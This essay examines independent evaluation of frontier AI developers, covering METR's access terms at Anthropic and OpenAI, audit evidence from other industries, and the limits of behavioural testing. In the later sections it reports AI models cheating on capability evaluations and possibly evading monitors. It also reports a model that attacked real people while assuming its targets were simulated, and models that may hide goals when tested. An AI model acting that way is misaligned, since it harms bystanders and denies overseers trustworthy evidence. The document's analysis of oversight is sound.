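- Who selects the evaluator? A company that makes its own choice can pick someone it expects to be lenient, or drop someone who was too strict.
- Who pays? An evaluator who lives on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy.
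- What may the evaluator see? An honest expert can still miss a problem if the evidence is in a system they can't open.
- Who controls publication? If the company can block or edit a report, the public may hear only the good news.

An evaluator who does well on one of the three criteria (access, pay and freedom to publish) can do badly on another. Someone who takes a fee from the developer but can publish anything may tell the public more than an unpaid expert who needs permission. Greater access also makes it harder to publish freely, because the company has a better argument for controlling the report when the evaluator has seen more of its secrets. In 2026 developers let outsiders see much more than before, but usually kept considerable control over what those outsiders could publish.

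The table applies the four tests to four of METR's 2026 projects and, for comparison, to the audits Illinois will require from 2028.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | What may the evaluator see? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four developers, February to March | METR and each developer, by agreement | METR's donors | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and other non-public evidence | METR, but each developer approved the non-public evidence it could disclose |
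| Pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, July to August | The three organisations, by agreement | METR's donors, for METR's part | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR's study of the pace of development at Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors | Internal data, results from unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
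| METR's resident team at Anthropic, announced in October | Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | METR, apart from limited redactions that it may describe |
| Illinois's annual audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |

Under all of these arrangements, developers have too much say over who evaluates them. METR can't enter a developer's offices without an invitation, and developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors.

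The February assessment set a useful precedent on publication. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they "had no editorial control". METR thanked them for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

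### Who funds METR

Donors fund METR, which says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. No developer can threaten to withhold payment from METR, and experiments in other industries suggest that auditors report more accurately when the companies they examine don't pay them.

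Developers give METR access to their models and large amounts of free usage, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could end the free usage or decline to invite METR back, even if it had never paid METR anything. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has also written that METR competes directly with frontier developers for staff. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

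METR's record with Anthropic is reassuring evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer publicly without losing access. In May 2026 METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument that automated AI research posed very little catastrophic risk. It criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the sample size, the company's framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But this is one company's response to one critic, and nobody outside the industry can count the evaluations that never took place because a developer expected criticism.

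A sceptic could also suspect METR of the opposite bias, towards finding danger, because its stated mission includes helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI and its donors presumably share that concern. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, which at least helps readers judge for themselves.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers access comparable to its own employees'. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers and evaluators had been worried about developers influencing supposedly independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information.

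Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

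Anthropic has waived its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR's right to object publicly should discourage Anthropic from redacting passages merely because they are embarrassing. But METR can't show readers the missing passage, so readers would have to decide whom to believe. Legal privilege could also cover more than it first appears to, because some of the most informative records may become privileged if a company asks its lawyers to lead an incident investigation.

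Results from the lowest tier deserve much more caution, because Anthropic can withhold unfavourable ones. System cards would be easier to interpret if they stated each evaluator's tier.

The METR team needs information from employees as well as access to tools, because much of what matters may be known only to employees. UA.News reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. Employees may still wonder what will happen to them if they do, and SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to a private evaluator. An explicit written promise not to punish anyone for talking to an evaluator would therefore be worthwhile.

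### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice. METR's researchers will have to read as much as employees do while also designing their own evaluations, so they will leave some things unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

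John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would copy Anthropic. Both work in an industry that could gain from more demand for outside checks.

A team of six researchers could discover that a company is habitually careless, but could easily miss a single disastrous decision. Suppose Anthropic makes 2,000 decisions a year that affect safety, and each researcher can examine two a week. In 50 weeks, the team could examine 600 decisions, or 30%. If the researchers chose at random and ten of the 2,000 decisions were seriously wrong, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one was seriously wrong, they would have a 30% chance of finding it.

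The researchers can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest decisions, if they know where those are. Employee-level access should help them find out. An auditor at AAL-3, the second-highest of the proposed assurance levels, would have more authority than this and could examine any system or decision.

Krell's point about rotation applies however large the team becomes. People who share an office for years may adopt its assumptions or find it awkward to accuse a colleague. METR could reduce this risk by rotating researchers and having staff who have never worked at Anthropic review their drafts.

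### The pilot at OpenAI

Tests of a finished model can't settle some important questions. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that models might be getting better at evading the system that monitors them. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't rule this out, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. This project was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach, over which California later sued OpenAI. According to CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

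CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. METR tries to limit what its own people know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Attackers can also target evaluators to steal information. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

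The two researchers found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report on them, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public and that they expected more transparency in future.

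OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

Independent researchers found the flaws through their own tests, so the public has good evidence that they existed, but it has only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. OpenAI probably did fix them, since the flaws weakened its own protection and the evaluators might test again. But it could be mistaken, because a patch may block the method the researchers used and leave a similar one open, or a later update may undo the patch. OpenAI's statement also covers only flaws that affected production safeguards.

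An evaluator could check the fixes by rerunning the original attacks on the current system and then trying variations. This would probably take much less time than finding the flaws did. The developer and evaluator could agree at the outset on a return visit, and the public summary could then state how many flaws the developer had fixed and how many of those fixes the evaluator had tested.

A return visit would also show how far the system had changed. METR and Redwood assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Their findings may no longer describe the system OpenAI uses, which could now be better or worse.

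OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details secret, because describing the flaws could help someone exploit them. The restriction on disclosing redactions is harder to justify. Disclosing that a paragraph was missing would let readers know the summary was incomplete while revealing very little to an attacker.

METR had looser terms for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, and METR had an "informal understanding" that the review was checking for confidential information and intellectual property. METR thinks it very reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks. But an evaluator with only an informal understanding would have little basis for objecting if a developer used the review to soften a criticism.

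### METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic

METR's deepest study so far also produced one of its most heavily redacted reports. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development, and it published the results on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

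METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because it thought they had answered with little effort and that one person's speed was a poor guide to the whole company's.

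METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in them. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

The redactions make METR's forecast especially hard to check. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. But it acknowledged that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in its final view. Readers can't see why METR's view changed because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

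METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

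McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to any particular redaction. A second evaluator could read the full report and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it, without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

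Anthropic's willingness to let the finding appear doesn't make the finding much more credible, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress may please investors even while alarming people who fear losing control of AI.

The earlier beliefs of METR's researchers are better evidence for its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Their change of mind suggests that the hidden evidence was strong and makes it less likely that METR found only what it expected to find.

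METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers could not have discovered from the public report alone. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, so the public version misled readers more about the pace of development than about the overall danger. METR's staff could also disagree with the company in public. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI research.

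McCandlish said that this study began well before the resident team and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, while the resident team's terms allow it to redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. An explanation of why research has sped up doesn't obviously fit any of these. If the resident team reports on the same subject, readers can see whether Anthropic's new terms let METR publish more.

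### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, extending the idea of outside checks well beyond Anthropic. UA.News lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'.

The accord calls for an independent external auditor, a phrase that could describe almost any row of the table above. A company could claim to have one if it hired a firm that depends on its fees, chose the files the firm sees and kept the report secret. A company that gave a donor-funded team unrestricted access and let it publish could make the same claim. The terms of the auditor's contract will therefore matter more than the company's signature on the accord. The most useful thing a signatory could publish is that contract,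 or at least its clauses on dismissal, access and redaction.

Even under a generous contract, the company chooses its auditor unless someone else has a say. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed organisations for some reviews, and the European Commission can already appoint its own experts.

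## Self-reporting and paid auditors in other industries

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed that arrangement for about half of a large group of plants and kept it for the rest. Their trial is probably the best evidence from any industry on whether auditors report truthfully on the companies that hire them.

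### The Gujarat trial

The old system had strict written rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that since 1996 heavily polluting plants had needed a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

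Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and gave most of them only a cursory review.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

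- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

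The other 240 plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' readings.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
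| The same, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the limit, but the repeat checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors mostly reported readings just under the limit rather than very low ones, presumably because these were less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

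The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping them at the 99th percentile nearly halves the estimate, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

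But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report would bring a heavy penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

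The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't prove that auditors shouldn't take money from the companies they audit, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor paid from the pool, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered on its own, since the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped when the bonus began.

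Two years may also be too short to show how well the system would work over time. The researchers warn that the people doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditor, so neither the plant nor officials can choose. Plants still pay for the audits, but the fee is fixed, so a plant can't offer more for a better report.

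In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by a project's owner, which might let owners choose their auditors again. The ministry states that the audits supplement government inspections and do not replace them.

### Auditors in supply chains

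Large brands often send auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when it had visited the same supplier before.

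This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because the auditors were not randomly assigned, and a count of reported violations doesn't show which reports were accurate. A returning team might also find fewer problems partly because the factory has fixed some. Still, the result on payment is consistent with Gujarat's, in a different industry and across many countries. The result on training raises a concern for AI, where few people yet have the skills to audit a developer, because an independent but inexperienced auditor could miss as much as a compromised one.

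### Companies that report their own violations

The best evidence for self-reporting comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators shifted enforcement effort away from these companies, and the results suggest this was justified.

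*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier version of the study, found that facilities with clean records had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution after they began policing themselves, but found no evidence of this at facilities with poor records. Self-reporting seems to have helped good facilities improve while giving regulators little information about how to improve the bad ones.

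Toffel and Short explain this with the economics of signalling. A gesture separates careful companies from careless ones only if careless companies would find it too burdensome to make. Confessing to a violation is risky because it tells the regulator about something it might never have found. Most voluntary programmes ask for much less. One of the agency's recycling schemes let companies join by filling in a short form, with no further investment. Another gave its members flags, posters and press release templates regardless of their results. Toffel and Short report that most earlier studies found little connection between joining such programmes and behaving better.

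By this standard, Anthropic's admission that it made errors in training and monitoring Mythos Preview is more informative than any developer's general statement that it follows its framework.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep promises to regulate themselves, using data on American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to follow through.

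Surveillance helped and threats didn't, plausibly because a company that makes a promise to get out of trouble mainly wants the regulator to see it, while a company that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and routine inspections help it keep its promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Neither study was an experiment, so the companies that volunteered may have been those whose managers had already decided to improve.

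Frontier AI developers met one of these conditions when they voluntarily signed the Seoul commitments, but they mostly lack the other because no American regulator routinely inspects them.

### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. European law required an outside body to certify PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

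TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

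PIP deliberately failed to comply but gave its certifier convincing evidence that it did. Verification failed because PIP controlled what the certifier saw. A woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud by showing that the company wasn't buying the approved gel. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records or make surprise visits, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. New EU rules adopted that year require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

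Boeing partly certified its own 737 MAX, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

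Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

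Boeing's demonstration of compliance was therefore misleading, and verification failed because the FAA had delegated much of it to people whose careers depended on Boeing. But better verification might not have been enough. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had met the certification rules, and the investigators took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. The four-second assumption was consistent with FAA guidance, so an inspector who checked every form against that guidance could have passed the aircraft.

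Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became extremely safe. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but gave the FAA more control over which employees represent the agency and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

### Who audits the auditors

Companies still pay their own financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work.

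Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors instead of managers. It required chief executives to certify the accounts personally. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

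Inspections seem to improve audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could inspect with foreign auditors whose governments blocked its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its internal controls.

In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in their 2023 inspections, the inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors concentrate on riskier ones, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct. But auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, and few people would have known about these weaknesses without the inspections.

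Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would do some of what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A new body could also go further than Sarbanes-Oxley by assigning auditors to developers.

### Why paperwork and practice come apart

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fraud. They argued that organisations adopt policies, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. These make an organisation look legitimate, whether or not they help it do its work. When a procedure gets in the way, staff keep it on paper and carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organisations avoid close inspection, because it would reveal the gap between procedure and practice,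 and rely on everyone's good faith instead.

An AI developer could decouple its framework from its practice in this way even if every employee were honest. The policy team would sincerely promise to test every model, the product team would treat a small update as exempt, and neither would have a reason to check with the other.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished this from another kind of gap, in which an organisation follows a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. A compliance review can detect a policy that staff ignore, but it takes an adequacy review to detect that a policy doesn't work even when staff follow it. The 737 MAX suggests how much damage this second kind of gap can do.

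The main objection to Meyer and Rowan is that decoupling is far from inevitable. The facilities Short and Toffel studied were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them. A policy adopted for show can also change a company later, because the company may hire people to run the policy and they may then insist on following it. So decoupling explains why there might be a gap between a company's policy and its practice, but outsiders can't use it to determine whether a particular company has one.

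Michael Power, an accounting professor, raised similar doubts about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997), writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. He argued that auditors often can't observe the quality of the work, so they check the organisation's quality-control system instead. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit. The audit reassures the public, but the work may be no better. After a scandal, people usually demand more audits, and few ask whether auditing was the right tool.

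TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP and certified its quality system, but never tested the implants. An AI audit would be similar if it confirmed that a developer had a safety committee, a testing policy and a signed record of every meeting, without running a test.

The Gujarat experiment is the best reply to Power's critique of auditing. The state's old audits were close to ritual, and the regulator knew it. The researchers kept the audits but changed the auditors' incentives and had someone measure the pollution again, and the plants became cleaner. Power's argument is strongest against audits that never examine what they are supposed to control.

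### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator puts the same pressure on that evaluator as the plants in Gujarat put on their auditors. This pressure doesn't depend on the technology, so the evidence on how audits go wrong probably applies fairly well to AI.

The evidence on how to fix these problems is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of gas, and a reading was either above it or below it. AI developers set their own thresholds, often in words, and two honest experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. A bonus for accuracy would be very hard to design without an agreed right answer.

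The engineering colleges could also repeat a measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. An AI model or its settings may have changed between tests, so a discrepancy would be much weaker evidence that the first evaluator had lied.

In the other industries, visible failures such as ruptured implants and aircraft crashes eventually led investigators back to the paperwork. When an AI developer skips a biological test, there is usually no visible failure to prompt an investigation, so it is riskier to wait for failures to reveal which auditors are bad.

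Random assignment would also be less effective for frontier AI than in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth. If there were three, each would expect to audit the same developer again soon. The developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, which is much of the benefit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would in frontier AI.

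The plants in Gujarat responded to more honest reports because the regulator could close them. Such reports would have less effect on AI developers if the penalty for an unfavorable one were a $1 million fine, though customers and investors might also react.

Some parts of an AI audit are much more like a pollution reading than others. For example, two auditors who check the deployment log will agree on whether a release has an earlier test record. A regulator could have someone recheck a random fifth of these records, as the colleges did in Gujarat, without first settling how much danger makes a model count as dangerous. If an auditor had wrongly passed ten releases, and each had a separate 20% chance of a recheck, the rechecks would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one.

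## What outside verification can and cannot establish about a model

An auditor with a complete deployment log can tell whether a release has an earlier test record, but could read every file the company owns and still not know whether the released model pursues a goal it doesn't reveal. Giving auditors better access and more independence makes a company's records easier to check, but doesn't help with claims that nobody knows how to check.

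The table ranks six claims by how far an independent party can confirm them.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What can go wrong | How far confirmation goes today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has published a safety framework | Read it and keep a dated copy | The company changes the text but keeps the version number | Anyone can confirm it |
| Staff tested every model before release | Match the full deployment log to the test records | Someone invented a record or removed a release from the log | Confirmable with inside access |
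| Customers use the model that staff tested | Compare digital fingerprints of the two | The outsider has to trust whoever computes the fingerprints | Prototypes work, but major cloud services don't offer them |
| The model can do something dangerous | Get the model to do it | The model may have cheated | Confirmable, if someone examines how the model did it |
| The model can't do something dangerous | Try hard to make it succeed | A better method or more attempts might work | Only as far as the attempts went |
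| The model has no hidden aim | No accepted method exists | The model may behave well because it recognises the test | Not confirmable |

The order in the middle is debatable. Anyone with an account can show that a public model writes working attack code, but confirming that the tested model is the same as the one on sale requires the developer's cooperation.

One genuine success proves that a model has a capability, but an evaluator has to make sure the success is genuine. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. UK AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

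Bad behaviour in a test also counts as evidence, even if the model thought nothing was real. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people.

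A model's failure at a dangerous task in testing proves much less about its abilities than a success would. Suppose a model succeeds at the task once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing them all fail, while a criminal who makes 10,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once. The evaluator can truthfully report that 300 attempts failed, but not that the model is incapable of the task.

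### The case against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies now depend on claims that tests can't support. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives or catastrophic abilities.
2. Behavioural tests, including red teaming, record only what a model does while someone is testing it.
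3. A model that hides a property during the test produces the same record as a model without it.
4. A clean record therefore can't establish that the property is absent, however good the test is.
5. Evidence from inside the model could help, but the methods are immature and independent evaluators rarely have the access to use them.

The third step is exactly true only of a model that hides perfectly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the model then passes every test. If the tests would lead such a model to reveal its aim 90% of the time, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If they would do so half the time, it should fall to about 2.6%, and if they never would, it should stay at 5%. The evaluator can't determine from the clean record which of these figures to use.

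The first step is the most disputable. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk and to be truthful about it, and a company can do both without proving that its model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a law without anyone verifying the underlying safety claim, but they object that people then treat the claim as better supported than it is.

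A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, "Our model has no hidden objectives, because it showed none in 5,000 tests" is fragile even if the model is harmless and the company ran every test honestly.

For each law or policy, the audit gap compares the level of access that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes (*A*) with the level independent verifiers can routinely get (*V*). Seth and Sankarapu use a five-level scale, which starts with observing a model's behaviour and rises through documents and partial access to full access to its internals and beyond. There is a gap if *V* is lower than *A*. They rate it amber if secure forms of access could close it, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers don't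 currently have at scale.

Seth and Sankarapu applied this to 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. They rated SB 53 red and the EU's rules for the most capable models amber. Singapore's AI Verify, which breaks broad principles into specific tests, came out best, because outsiders can check many of its narrower claims from a model's behaviour alone.

These ratings involve considerable judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. They also based *V* on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic has since narrowed the gap at one company, but the gap in method remains because METR's researchers can't read a model's aims from a file.

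### What tests of model internals have shown

A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it works out a reply. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that tests for a pattern in those numbers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with scores between 0.96 and 0.999. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

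At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. This is impressive, but if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, an auditor would still have to examine about ten false alarms for every real case.

In another study, teams competed to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. A third study found that a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a request could drop sharply just before it started its answer, and that drop could not be seen from the answer alone.

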